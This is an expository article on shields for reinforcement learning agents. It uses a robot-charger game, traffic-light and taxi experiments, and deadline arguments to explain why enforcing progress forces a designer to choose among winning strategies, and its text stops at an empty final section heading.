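# Choosing the strategy that a progress-enforcing shield imposes on a learning agent

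## What does a shield that enforces progress have to choose?

Shielding is a reinforcement learning technique in which a separate program, the shield, blocks or replaces some of a learning agent's actions so that the agent's behaviour meets a formal requirement. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error. In each round it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds it arrives at a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as it can find. Researchers score a policy by its average reward per step or by its discounted return r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and gives early rewards more weight.

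Reward alone is a poor way to enforce a rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent must try actions to find out what they do, and that even after training, a penalty for unsafe actions doesn't guarantee that the agent will always avoid them. A shield guarantees this both during and after training, provided that its model of the world is right.

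*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield corrects the agent's proposed action where necessary (or, in some later designs, the probabilities it proposes for each action). Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one trained without a shield, though Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the shield outputs, because otherwise the agent misjudges the action it proposed. Deciding which actions to allow is the same problem in both positions.

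To solve it, the designer builds a game graph, a finite graph of states in which some moves belong to the agent and the rest to the environment. The designer treats the environment as an opponent who may do the worst thing available. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone steers north out of one cell of the map in a south-west wind, which either leaves it on course or pushes it into the cell to the north-east. A probabilistic model would assign a probability to each outcome, while in the game graph the opponent picks the outcome. An infinite path through the graph is called a play, and a finite opening stretch of a play is called a history.

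Requirements come in two basic types, safety and liveness. Safety means that something bad never happens, for example that the drone never hits a building. A play that breaks a safety requirement does so at a definite moment, and no continuation can undo the violation. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening, such as the drone returning to its base again and again. Every finite history has some continuation that meets a liveness requirement, so a monitor can never establish from a finite record that the requirement has failed, as Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) point out in *Reactive Safety*. "Progress" is a convenient name for the recurring kind of liveness.

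The simplest progress requirement is the Büchi objective, under which the play must visit a given set of goal states infinitely often. The parity objective generalises it. Each state has a number, and the highest number that occurs infinitely often in the play must be even. If goal states have the number 2 and all other states have 1, this is the same as the Büchi objective. Parity objectives can express every omega-regular requirement, meaning any requirement that a finite automaton reading infinite sequences can check. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) build a shield for this whole class in *Follow the STARs*.

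### Why safety leaves nothing to choose

The winning region of a game is the set of states from which the agent can guarantee the requirement whatever the environment does. For a safety requirement, the algorithm works backwards from the set of bad states. It repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the play into the set built so far, whichever move the agent makes, until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, and the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

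A hot-water tank example in the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues shows why one has to compute so far ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inflow valve is open. After the valve is switched, it must stay in its new position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres causes no immediate overflow, but three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres while nothing flows out, and the agent cannot legally close the valve in time. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve whenever the level is above 93 litres.

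A restriction is a rule that gives, after each history, a non-empty set of moves that the agent may make. It is winning if every play it allows meets the requirement. One restriction includes another if it allows every play that the other allows. A winning restriction is most permissive if it includes all other winning restrictions.

For safety, the most permissive winning restriction is to allow every move that stays in the winning region. This restriction wins because the region contains no bad state, the environment cannot move out of it, and the agent always has a move that stays inside. No winning restriction can allow more, because once the agent leaves the region, the environment can force a bad state. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz prove this in *Permissive strategies*. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) expresses the same rule as a list of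 forbidden moves, which a program can compute in time linear in the number of moves.

The requirement and the model therefore determine the shield, leaving the designer nothing to choose. The agent can still follow any policy that is safe within the model, including the best one, so the shield reduces reward no more than the safety requirement itself does.

All of this assumes that safety is absolute. If the designer accepts some probability of disaster, even a safety shield requires a choice. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 there is a model with only five states in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the requirement tolerates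 disaster with probability one half. A policy may take the fatal action in either state but not in both, and a shield that observes the agent in one state cannot tell what it would have done in the other. The shield can assign all the tolerated risk to one state or split it between the two in any proportion. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. This model has infinitely many saturated shields, none of which allows every policy that another allows.

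### The charger game

Progress requires a choice without any probabilities at all. Suppose a robot has two work sites, A and B, and a charger, C. From each place it can move to either of the others, and each move earns a reward:

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | – | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – |

The robot must visit C infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective with one goal state. The agent chooses every move, so none of the difficulty comes from an opponent. Without the requirement, the best policy is to shuttle between A and B, earning 3 and 1 in turn for an average of 2 per step, and the robot never charges.

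An algorithm can find the winning region of a Büchi game by ranking states by their distance to the goal. Goal states have rank 0. Each subsequent rank goes to the unranked states where the agent has a move to a ranked state, and to the unranked environment states whose moves all lead to ranked states. A state's rank is the number of steps within which the agent can force a visit to the goal, and an agent that always moves to a lower rank will reach it. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) uses this method, called the attractor construction. Because the agent must visit the goal repeatedly, the algorithm then discards any goal state from which the agent cannot force a return and recomputes the ranks, until there are no more goal states to discard.

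In the charger game, C has rank 0 and both A and B have rank 1. From C the agent can leave and return in two moves. All three states are in the winning region and every move stays there, so the recipe for safety forbids nothing. A shield that follows it therefore lets the agent move between A and B forever without reaching C. Bernet and colleagues make the same point with a two-state game.

No single move does any harm. Moving from A to B leaves the charger one step away, as before, no matter how many times the agent has already made the trip. A shield that blocks only the moves that put the requirement out of reach will therefore never block anything. To enforce progress, the shield must at some point block a move that is harmless by itself, and the requirement does not specify when.

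Randomness alone can provide a weaker guarantee. An agent that goes to C with probability at least one in a hundred at every step when it is elsewhere will charge infinitely often with probability one, even if no shield intervenes. This is called winning almost surely. Winning surely requires every allowed play to meet the requirement, and the endless shuttle remains an allowed play even when its probability is zero. A learning agent may also lose the weaker guarantee, because training adjusts the probabilities according to the reward, which in this game favours charging less and less often.

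### Caps without a largest cap

One restriction that does win lets the agent make at most m moves between A and B during each absence from C, and then allows only the move to C. With m = 0, the agent can only go out to a work site and straight back. With m = 1, it can also make the round C→A→B→C in either direction. Every cap m wins because every absence ends within m + 2 steps, counting the way out and the way back. A larger cap allows everything a smaller one does, plus some longer absences.

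A designer who wants the shield to interfere as little as possible would choose the highest cap, but there is no highest cap. Combining all the caps, so that the shield allows a move whenever some cap allows it, would not enforce progress. After 10 moves between A and B, a cap of 11 allows another, after 11 moves a cap of 12 does, and so on. The combined rule never sends the robot to C, so the robot can stay away for ever.

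Every play that some cap allows is good, but a shield that allows all of these plays also allows a bad one. This happens because a shield works on histories, move by move, so if it allows every finite opening of an infinite play, it allows the play. Bernet and colleagues state this as a lemma and use it to prove that there is no most permissive winning restriction when some infinite play stays inside the winning region and still breaks the requirement, as the shuttle does. Any winning restriction can be extended so that the agent may also follow the bad play to the end of any one finite opening, after which the original restriction takes over again. The extended restriction wins, since only the tail of a play decides whether it visits the goal infinitely often. A most permissive restriction would have to include the extensions for all openings, however long. It would then allow every finite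 opening of the bad play, and hence the bad play itself, so it would lose.

A designer can therefore enlarge any winning restriction in the charger game, because each one leaves out some opening of the shuttle that the designer can add and still win.

A shield can also enforce progress without a fixed cap. Suppose it allows one move between A and B in the first absence, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. Every absence ends, so this restriction wins, but no fixed cap allows all the plays it allows, because its limit eventually exceeds any cap. Nor does it allow all the plays that the cap of 10 allows, since that cap permits ten moves in the first absence. A designer therefore cannot tell which of these two restrictions is more permissive by comparing the plays they allow.

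### Two rules that exclude each other

A capped shield needs memory because it has to count. A designer may prefer a simpler shield whose decision depends only on the current state, for which the choice takes a different form.

Suppose the shield forbids only the move from B to A. The robot can still go from A to B, but from B it can only go to the charger, so it visits C again and again. Forbidding only the move from A to B works equally well. Neither rule allows everything the other does, since only the first allows the round C→A→B→C and only the second allows C→B→A→C. If the shield allows in each state every move that either rule allows there, it allows all six moves, and the robot can again shuttle between A and B forever without visiting C.

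Among rules that depend only on the current state, neither of the two can be made more permissive, because allowing the one move it forbids loses the game. Permissiveness is therefore no reason to choose one over the other. The choice still affects the agent's reward, because one rule keeps the move with a reward of 3 and the other keeps the move with a reward of 1.

A shield with a little memory can reconcile the two. If it records whether the robot has already moved between A and B since it last charged, it can allow one such move, in either direction, each time the robot leaves the charger. This is the cap with m = 1. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) point out in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* that this works in general. A finite game has only finitely many memoryless winning strategies, so a designer can tag each one, use the tags as memory,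 and combine them all into one winning strategy. The combined strategy is still not the most permissive. In the charger game, a cap of 2 allows more than a cap of 1, so the designer still has to choose a cap.

### When a requirement forces a choice

The general result covers much more than Büchi objectives. Wen and colleagues, citing Ehlers and Finkbeiner, report that most permissive winning strategies exist exactly for requirements that amount to safety once you take both sides' moves into account. Ehlers and Finkbeiner call such requirements reactive safety.

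A requirement can be worded as liveness, with the word "eventually", and still amount to a safety rule. Ehlers and Finkbeiner describe a coffee machine with two rules. Whenever the user presses the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure at once or eventually brew; whenever the user presses the emergency button, it must stop brewing for good. The user may press the emergency button at any moment, and a machine that has put off the coffee can then no longer brew it. The only way to be certain of keeping both rules is to answer every request for coffee with an immediate failure signal. This is a safety rule, and it leaves the designer nothing to choose. In the charger game, by contrast, the designer has a choice because the charger is always within reach, so putting off charging is always harmless.

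This partly explains why most shields enforce only safety. Anand and colleagues give two reasons why liveness is harder to enforce. It is poorly suited to the permissive strategies that a minimally interfering shield needs, and it can be judged only in the infinite limit, while the shield has only a finite history.

Designers who still want progress need a rule for picking one winning restriction out of many. Bouyer and colleagues measure interference by attaching a penalty to every blocked move, and look for the winning restriction with the lowest average penalty. A deadline shield counts the steps since the last visit to the goal and forbids any move that would make the next visit late; Wen and colleagues tried counters of this sort on a robot in a small grid. If the designer knows the rewards beforehand, they can use them to select the strategy. Anand and colleagues build their shield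 on a strategy template, which describes many winning strategies at once through local rules on moves. These rules forbid some moves, allow others only finitely often, and require the agent to keep coming back to at least one move from a given group. The designer can also leave as much as possible to the learner and have the shield ensure only that progress stays achievable. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) takes a step in that direction. It uses GR(1) requirements, under which the system must meet its recurring goals if recurring assumptions about the environment hold. When the environment violates those assumptions, the shield adapts, weakening the goals only where necessary.

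## Can the shield pick the strategy that interferes least?

A designer who wants the shield to interfere as little as possible must first decide what counts as interference. It could mean the moves the shield removes in advance or the times it overrides the agent's proposed move. These can differ a good deal. In the charger game, a shield that forbids the move from B to A removes one of the six moves, but if the robot never tries that move, the shield never has to override the robot.

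### Allowing every memoryless winning strategy

No winning restriction in the charger game allows everything that the others allow, so in 2002 Bernet and colleagues proposed a weaker aim. They call a winning restriction permissive if it allows every play that at least one memoryless winning restriction allows. A restriction is memoryless if the moves it allows depend only on the current state. Bernet and colleagues wanted permissive restrictions because a controller with several options can carry on when a fault makes one temporarily unavailable, and because an engineer who refines the controller later has more behaviour to choose from.

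Every parity game has a permissive restriction, and Bernet and colleagues find one by turning the parity game into a safety game. They start from the fact that, if the game has n states with the odd number p, a play under a memoryless winning restriction visits those states at most n times in total before it meets a higher number. With more visits, the play would pass twice through the same state without meeting a higher number in between. Because the restriction has no memory, it would let the play repeat that stretch forever, and the play would lose.

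The shield keeps one counter for each odd number. Visiting a number raises its counter by one and resets the counters for all smaller numbers. A full counter carries over into the next, as digits do. The bad event is an overflow of the last counter. The safety recipe then applies, with the counter values as part of the state.

In the charger game, A and B have the number 1 and C has the number 2, so there is a single counter with a limit of two. The robot can visit at most two work sites before it charges, so it can move between A and B at most once each time it leaves the charger. This is the shield with cap m = 1, which also reconciled the two one-way rules.

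The construction's running time matches the best bound known in 2002 for the simpler problem of deciding who wins. There may be exponentially many combinations of counter values, but for each state the shield needs to store only the highest combination from which the agent can still win, because the agent can also win from any lower one.

The definition does not single out one restriction. Caps of 2 and 10, for example, also allow every play of every memoryless winning restriction. Bernet and colleagues observe the same in a small game where the shield could allow a certain detour once, or any number of times below five. They also mention a stricter standard, under which the restriction must include every winning strategy with a memory of a given size M. In the charger game, two memory values are enough for a strategy that visits four work sites per absence, so with M = 2 the smallest cap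 that qualifies is 3. Larger values of M raise this minimum further, so the designer has to choose M instead of a cap. The original definition rules out the cap of 0 and both one-way rules, but allows every cap of 1 or more.

A variant of the idea tolerates a fixed number of losing loops. Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2012), in *Down the Borel Hierarchy*, study Muller games, in which the requirement lists the sets of states that the play may visit infinitely often. Memoryless strategies are not always enough to win these games, so permissiveness needs a different standard. A losing loop is a set of states such that the agent loses if the play ends up circling through exactly that set. Each losing loop has a score, which goes up by one each time the play has visited the whole set and drops to zero when the play leaves it. An earlier theorem shows that the winning player can always keep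 every score at 2 or below. They therefore call a winning restriction permissive if it includes every strategy that keeps the scores within this limit, and they compute one from a safety game that stops as soon as a score reaches 3.

The only losing loop in the charger game consists of A and B. The sequence A, B, A, B completes it twice. The robot may then visit A once more, but another visit to B would complete the loop a third time. The resulting shield is a cap of 4.

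Two sensible constructions therefore give caps of 1 and 4 for the same game. The first comes from the number of work sites, and the second from a threshold that works in every Muller game. Neither cap depends on how often this robot should charge or what it earns between charges.

### A price on every blocked move

Comparing restrictions by the plays they allow leaves many pairs incomparable. Bouyer and colleagues avoid this by giving each restriction a number. Every move of the agent carries a weight of zero or more. Whenever the play is in one of the agent's states, the shield pays the total weight of the moves it blocks there. If pₜ is the payment at step t, the penalty of a play is its long-run average

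lim sup (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n as n grows,

or infinity if the play breaks the requirement. (The lim sup is the highest level to which the running average keeps returning.) The penalty of a restriction is that of the worst play it allows. Bouyer and colleagues prove that some winning restriction always achieves the lowest possible penalty.

The strategy that interferes least can be found by translating the problem into a mean-payoff parity game. In such a game, the agent chooses one move at a time and must earn the highest average reward it can while meeting a parity objective. The translation splits each of the agent's turns in two. First the agent names the set of moves it will allow. At A, for instance, the robot can name B alone, C alone, or both. Then the opponent picks a move from that set, so the agent's strategy is judged by the worst play it allows.

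Naming a set of moves gives a reward of minus twice the total weight of the moves left out. The factor of two compensates for splitting each step of the original game into two, which would otherwise halve the average. The extra positions get a number too low to influence the parity objective. An ordinary strategy in the new game then corresponds to a restriction in the original game, and its average reward is the negative of the restriction's penalty.

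A state with k moves has 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty sets of moves, so this game can be exponentially larger than the original. A second translation avoids this growth by going through the moves one at a time. For each move, the agent decides whether to allow or block it. When the agent allows a move, the opponent may mark it as the one to take, which cancels any earlier mark. After the last move, the play takes the marked move. If k is the largest number of moves from any state, each step of the original game becomes 2(k + 1) steps, and the penalty for blocking a move is 2(k + 1) times its weight.

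Bouyer and colleagues show that the opponent does equally well in the second game, even though it must decide about each move before it knows which others the agent will allow. The opponent has an optimal strategy that uses a fixed ranking of the moves in each state and takes the highest-ranked move that the agent allows. It can still follow this ranking when the moves come up one by one, by shifting the mark whenever the agent allows a higher-ranked move.

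The second translation shows that deciding whether there is a winning restriction with a penalty of at most x is in NP ∩ coNP, so both a yes and a no have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a no, the proof is a memoryless strategy for the opponent. Bouyer and colleagues also give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if all weights equal 1 and the number of different parity numbers is fixed. A Büchi objective needs only two such numbers, so the computation is manageable for the simplest progress requirements.

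Memory is the harder problem because the agent may need an unlimited amount, even though the opponent never needs any. In an example from Bouyer and colleagues, the agent has to block a self-loop now and then to keep returning to the goal. It can bring its average penalty down to zero by blocking the loop once every k moves and increasing k with each visit to the goal, but no shield with finite memory can reach zero.

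### What the average favours in the charger game

Let every move have weight 1. Under a cap of m, an agent that always tries to keep shuttling makes one move out, m moves between the work sites and one move back, and the shield blocks one move in those m + 2 steps. The penalty is therefore 1/(m + 2), which always falls as the cap rises, from 1/2 for a cap of 0 to 1/3 for a cap of 1 and 1/12 for a cap of 10.

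No fixed cap brings the penalty to zero, but the restriction whose limit grows by one with each absence does. After n absences, the shield has blocked at most n moves, while the number of steps has grown roughly with the square of n. Any restriction that puts a fixed limit on the length of absences has a penalty above zero, because a robot that keeps trying to shuttle is blocked at least once per absence. All restrictions with the lowest penalty therefore let the robot stay away for longer and longer, and a robot with a battery would eventually fail to come back. A designer who has to add a limit to the requirement before the measure gives an acceptable result has already made most of the choice, even if the requirement should have mentioned the battery from the start.

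The lowest penalty doesn't identify a single restriction either. Doubling the limit on each successive absence also brings the average to zero. So does a shield that forbids every move between A and B for the first million steps and only then lengthens the absences, because no finite initial period affects a long-run average. This is a serious flaw for a learning agent, which does much of its learning in that period.

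A designer can rule out ever-longer absences by limiting the shield's memory. The strategy with the lowest penalty is then the one that allows the longest absences the memory can track. Without memory, the only options are the two one-way rules, and both have a penalty of one half. If the shield forbids only the move from B to A, the worst play alternates between C and B, and the shield blocks a move at every second step. Forbidding only the move from A to B has the same effect at A. But under the first rule, the robot can follow the round C→A→B→C and earn 3 in three steps, an average of 1 per step. Under the second, its best round is C→B→A→C, which earns an average of one third.

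A restriction can allow clearly less than another and still have the same penalty, because the penalty depends only on the worst play. For example, the cap of 0 forbids both moves between the work sites, and its penalty is also one half.

The result depends heavily on taking an average. Brihaye and Goeminne's *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, an extended version of their 2023 conference paper, studies games in which the agent has to reach a goal only once, and adds up the penalties until it does. It keeps the total weight of the path separate from the penalty for blocked moves. The designer can prioritize one and use the other to break ties, or ask for the Pareto frontier, which is the set of all combinations where neither number can improve without worsening the other.

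Suppose the robot starts at A, has to reach C once, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step. A shield has to block at least one move, or the robot could shuttle forever. Blocking the move from A to B immediately gives a cost of 1 and a penalty of 1. No other restriction improves on either number, so the frontier is this single point. Adding up the penalties therefore favours the shortest trip, whereas averaging them favours ever-longer absences, even though the penalty for a blocked move is the same in both cases.

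### Can weights encode what matters?

Unequal weights can break the tie between the one-way rules, and Bouyer and colleagues allow any non-negative weights. If each move's weight is its reward, forbidding the move from A to B has a penalty of 3/2, and forbidding the move from B to A has a penalty of 1/2. The measure then selects the rule that keeps the move with the higher reward.

Weighting the moves works only if the shield has no memory. With unlimited memory, the shield can make the robot's absences from the charger longer and longer, so any finite weights average out to zero. Weights can express which move matters more, but in this game they cannot express that the robot should charge reasonably often.

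The designer also has to supply the weights before the agent starts learning. Using the rewards of single moves as weights isn't reliable, even when the designer knows them. The move from C to A earns nothing, so it would have weight 0, and the shield could block it without penalty. A shield that forbids both C→A and B→A leaves the robot able only to go back and forth between C and B, which earns nothing. Yet its penalty is one half, the same as for the shield that forbids only B→A and lets the robot earn an average of 1.

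A good weight would have to include the later rewards a move makes possible, and these depend on which other moves the shield allows. A designer who knew all this could choose the strategy directly by its reward, without using weights. The reply therefore holds best when the weights express something other than reward, for example that blocking a particular manoeuvre annoys a human operator.

### Counting overrides of a given controller

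Counting overrides instead of removed moves takes into account what the controller actually proposes. The quantitative shield, a post-shield design from 2019, uses this measure for controllers whose inner workings the designer cannot inspect, such as neural networks.

Its designers use traffic lights as their main example. They model the junction as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A state is the number of cars waiting in each of four queues, up to a maximum. At each step the light is green either for north and south or for east and west, and one car leaves each queue with a green light. Each of the four queues then gains a car with probability one half.

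The shield has to balance two scores, both of them long-run averages. The behaviour score charges for bad traffic, for instance for the difference between the number of cars waiting on the north-south road and the number on the east-west road. The interference score in its simplest form charges 1 whenever the shield changes an action. A small automaton computes each score, so that charges can depend on the past, and a second override in a row might cost 2. The designer picks a number w between 0 and 1, and the shield minimises the expected value of

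w × interference + (1 − w) × behaviour.

The shield can pick the strategy that interferes least against the worst possible controller. The problem is treated as a game in which the controller proposes actions that increase the total interference, the shield responds with actions that reduce it, and chance decides which cars arrive. Because the controller is treated as an opponent, the result holds for any controller, however badly trained, and nobody has to analyse the controller's network. The assumption is also pessimistic, since a trained controller usually has much the same goal as the shield, and the designers call it crude.

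An optimal shield for this game needs no memory beyond the current states of the two automata, so it is a look-up table with one entry for each combination of plant state, automaton states and proposed action. Optimal strategies in Bouyer and colleagues' game sometimes need infinite memory because progress is an absolute condition there, and the agent can satisfy it at a lower and lower penalty. The quantitative shield has no such condition and minimises the sum of the two scores. Its designers point out that keeping the scores separate would again require infinite memory, even in a game without chance.

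In the traffic experiments, the table had 2,592 entries and took minutes to compute. It took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with roughly 3 megabytes for the neural network. The designers trained the network with reinforcement learning in a traffic simulator and measured the total waiting time of all cars. For most values of w, the shield changed well under a tenth of the actions, and from 0.5 upwards it changed none. With w close to 0, it intervened often and waiting times went up, as expected when a simple table overrules a trained network. At 0.4, however, the shielded network did better than the network alone, even on the kind of traffic it had trained on. In simulated rush-hour traffic, which the network had not trained on, a shield that gave more weight to the busier queues helped for most values of w below 0.7.

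In one experiment on progress, a network that had seen too little variety in training performed well for about half of a simulation and then left the main road on red permanently. The number of waiting cars rose sharply. With the shield in place, traffic kept moving because the shield freed the junction by changing a total of 20 actions.

This is an encouraging result, but the shield did not enforce the rule that every direction eventually gets a green light. The designers mention such a rule as an alternative to the average-cost shield they used. They can guarantee a limit on the expected average cost in the model, but they add that this limit doesn't carry over to the real junction without some proven relation between the model and the junction. Even within the model, the limit doesn't guarantee progress. If w is high enough that the shield never intervenes, a stuck light stays stuck, and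 the shield is still optimal by the average-cost measure.

The charger game shows how sharp this can be. Let the behaviour score charge 1 for every step that starts at a work site, and let the controller never propose going to C. If the shield sends the robot to C after m moves between A and B, the total comes to

(1 − w) + (2w − 1)/(m + 2).

When w is below one half, the second term is negative and the total is lowest at m = 0, so the shield sends the robot back as soon as it arrives anywhere. When w is above one half, the total falls as m grows, so the shield's best choice is never to intervene, and the robot never charges. No value of w makes a cap of 5 or 10 the unique best choice.

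Averaging is a problem here too, because a robot that always returns to the charger, but after ever-longer absences, meets the Büchi objective while the share of its steps that start at a work site approaches 1. The same share approaches 1 for a robot that never charges, so a bound on this score cannot distinguish the two. The designer could use an automaton that counts steps away from the charger and adds to the score only from the tenth step onwards. The score would then favor a shield that waits, but the designer would have chosen the threshold of ten.

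### Following a learned expert

An alternative is to keep the requirement absolute and use the controller's advice only to choose among the strategies that meet it. In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) start from a neural network, called the wizard, that has learned to perform a task well without being given the requirement. Since a network is too large and complicated for the algorithms that solve games, they record many of its decisions and fit a decision tree, or a small set of trees, to imitate it. They call this imitation the magic book.

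They then set up a game in which the opponent reveals the state of the plant, and with it the action that the magic book recommends. The agent earns 1 when it follows the recommendation and 0 when it deviates. Among the strategies that always meet the requirement, it looks for the one with the highest guaranteed number of agreements. The resulting controller is correct on every run and agrees with the magic book at least that many times. The guaranteed agreement is with the trees, which only approximate the network.

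The test case was a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid with three passengers, each of whom reappears at a random place after the taxi collects them. The requirement was to visit a gas station at least once every t steps, with t = 30. Over 1,000 steps, the controllers collected the following average numbers of passengers:

| Controller | Single decision tree | Five small trees |
|---|---|---|
| Magic book alone, no gas station | 147 | 154 |
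| Correct controller that follows it | 122 | 96 |

The network, which also ignored the gas station, collected 159. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that a correct controller built without any advice would have visited the gas station and collected nobody. The advice therefore clearly helps a lot. But imitating a good adviser more closely does not guarantee more reward. In the table, the five trees imitate the network better than the single tree does, yet the correct controller that follows them does much worse. The experiment also does not include the best possible controller that meets the requirement, so it cannot show how much of the loss comes from visiting the gas station and how much from the method.

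Unlike a shield, the finished controller runs without the network, which helps on small devices. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also placed a wall on the grid that had not been there in training. The shielded network got stuck at the wall because the shield could only replace each forbidden action with an arbitrary other one. Their controller found a way across by heading for places where the decision trees in the magic book largely agreed.

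An expert breaks the tie in the charger game. The expert here is a robot that has learned without the charging requirement and prefers early rewards, so it goes from C to A and then shuttles between A and B. A shield that forbids the move from B to A overrides this robot once every three steps, while one that forbids the move from A to B overrides it once every two steps. Counting overrides therefore favours forbidding the move from B to A, which is also the rule that earns more. No one has to supply weights, because the expert's behaviour already reflects the rewards. Against a controller that acts as an opponent, the two rules tie again, at one override every two steps.

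The advantage depends on having an expert before the shield exists. An agent at the start of its training proposes more or less random actions, so deferring to them gives the shield no information about which moves are valuable. Every disagreement also counts the same, whether it harms the agent's performance a little or a lot. Agreement alone cannot determine how long the robot may stay away. A cap of m overrides the shuttling expert once in m + 2 steps, so a higher cap always looks better. This problem did not come up in the taxi experiment, because the requirement already contained a limit of 30 steps.

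## What does a deadline guarantee, and what does it cost?

In the experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, a taxi had to visit a gas station at least once every 30 steps. The rule is meant to keep the taxi refuelling, but it is a safety requirement because any violation happens at a definite moment. A designer who knows how long a robot's battery lasts can write that limit into the requirement in the same way, and a most permissive shield then exists. A designer who knows only that the robot must keep charging can also set a deadline, but has to choose its length.

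### Adding a counter to the game

A deadline of d means that the next visit to the goal must come within d steps of the last one. The designer pairs every state of the game graph with a counter, which is 0 at a goal state and goes up by one with every move that ends anywhere else. The visit is late if the counter reaches d, so every pair with a counter of d is a bad state. Applying the usual method for safety to these pairs gives the most permissive restriction that meets the deadline.

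The new graph has up to d times as many states as the old one, and the computing time grows in the same proportion. For a Büchi objective, the shield can instead store one rank per state and keep one counter, as long as d is large enough for every state in the winning region. A state of rank r is safe while at least r steps remain, so the shield allows a move if the number of steps left afterwards is at least the rank of the state the move leads to.

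The ranks also give the smallest feasible deadline. If the worst rank is R, the environment can delay the visit from some state for R steps, so no shorter deadline works everywhere. A goal state may need one more step, because the agent has to leave it before it can return, so a deadline of R + 1 always works. In the charger game, R is 1 and the smallest deadline is 2, which allows only the trip out and straight back. A deadline of d in this game is the same as a cap of m = d − 2.

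Ranks are based on the worst-case environment. If a robot usually gets home in 8 steps but could need 20 in the worst case, a deadline of 25 leaves it only 5 free steps when it is at its farthest point.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, use the same idea for limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which depend on a vehicle's last few positions. For a rule about every k + 1 consecutive states, they play the safety game on histories instead of states. They prove that storing k past states is sufficient for a shield and, in general, necessary. A deadline is a rule of this kind, since it requires a goal state among every d consecutive states. It is an unusually easy one because the shield only needs to track how long ago the last visit was. In a graph with n states, a counter with d values replaces up to nᵈ⁻¹ histories. Deadlines are also regular safety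 properties, which a finite automaton can monitor. *RECREG* (2026) develops a recovery-based shield for these properties.

A deadline shield is the most permissive only for its own deadline. As with the caps, the next longer deadline always allows more.

### Why every sure shield contains deadlines

A designer cannot avoid picking a deadline by building another kind of shield if the shield must surely enforce progress. For any shield that surely enforces a Büchi objective on a finite game graph, and any history it allows, there is a number D such that every allowed continuation visits the goal within D steps.

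Suppose there were no such number. The shield would then allow goal-avoiding continuations of every length. These form a tree, with the history at the root and each continuation branching into its one-move extensions. The tree is infinite, but each point has only finitely many branches because the graph is finite. At least one branch from the root therefore has infinitely many points beyond it. The same holds at the next point along that branch, and so on without end, which gives an infinite path (this is König's lemma). The path is a play that never visits the goal again. The shield allows every finite opening of this play, so it allows the play itself and does not enforce the objective.

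Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games* (2006), state the corresponding fact for a goal that the agent has to reach only once: winning eventually and winning within some bound are the same thing. For repeated visits they can differ, because D may depend on the history. The shield that allows one more move between A and B in each absence has a deadline after every history, but the deadlines grow along the run. (Growing deadlines can even be necessary for the best possible reward.)

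The deadlines of a shield with finite memory cannot grow forever. Suppose the shield has K memory states and the graph has n states outside the goal. If the play goes through more than nK consecutive states without a goal visit, some combination of graph state and memory state occurs twice, and the shield would allow the stretch in between to repeat forever. Every visit must therefore come within nK + 1 steps of the last. In the charger game, n is 2, and the one-way rules use no memory beyond the current state, so K is 1. The bound is 3 steps, which is the length of the round C→A→B→C.

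In *Finitary Fairness* (1998), Alur and Henzinger prove a version of this for schedulers, the programs that decide which of several processes runs next. A fair scheduler never neglects a process forever. Letting one process run once, then twice, then three times, and so on, between the turns of another is still fair, but a scheduler with finite memory cannot produce this pattern. Alur and Henzinger conclude that any real scheduler that makes no random choices must have a bound on how long a process waits, even if nobody knows what the bound is.

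A shield with finite memory can still have deadlines too long to be useful. With a 64-bit counter, for example, it could let the robot stay away for longer than any battery lasts. Even when a designer chooses a shield by some other criterion, that choice also sets the deadlines, so it is worth calculating them.

The argument from König's lemma fails for almost-sure guarantees. Alur and Henzinger point out that a scheduler that picks one of two processes by a fair coin toss is fair with probability one, but the probability that there is any bound on how long a process waits is zero. Anand and colleagues' shield adjusts action probabilities, so the lemma alone does not give it a deadline.

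For Büchi objectives, Chatterjee and Henzinger report that the agent can win with a fixed bound from exactly the same states as without one. With three or more parity numbers, insisting on a fixed bound can make a winnable game unwinnable. In their example (with the numbers adapted to the convention that the highest one counts), the agent goes from a state numbered 1 to a waiting state numbered 0. There the environment can either stay or move on to a state numbered 2, from which the play starts again. If the environment stays forever, the highest recurring number is 0. If it keeps moving on, the highest is 2, so the agent wins either way. But the environment can wait one step in the first round, two in the second and so on, so there is no fixed bound on the number of steps between a 1 and the next 2.

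### Counting rounds when progress depends on the environment

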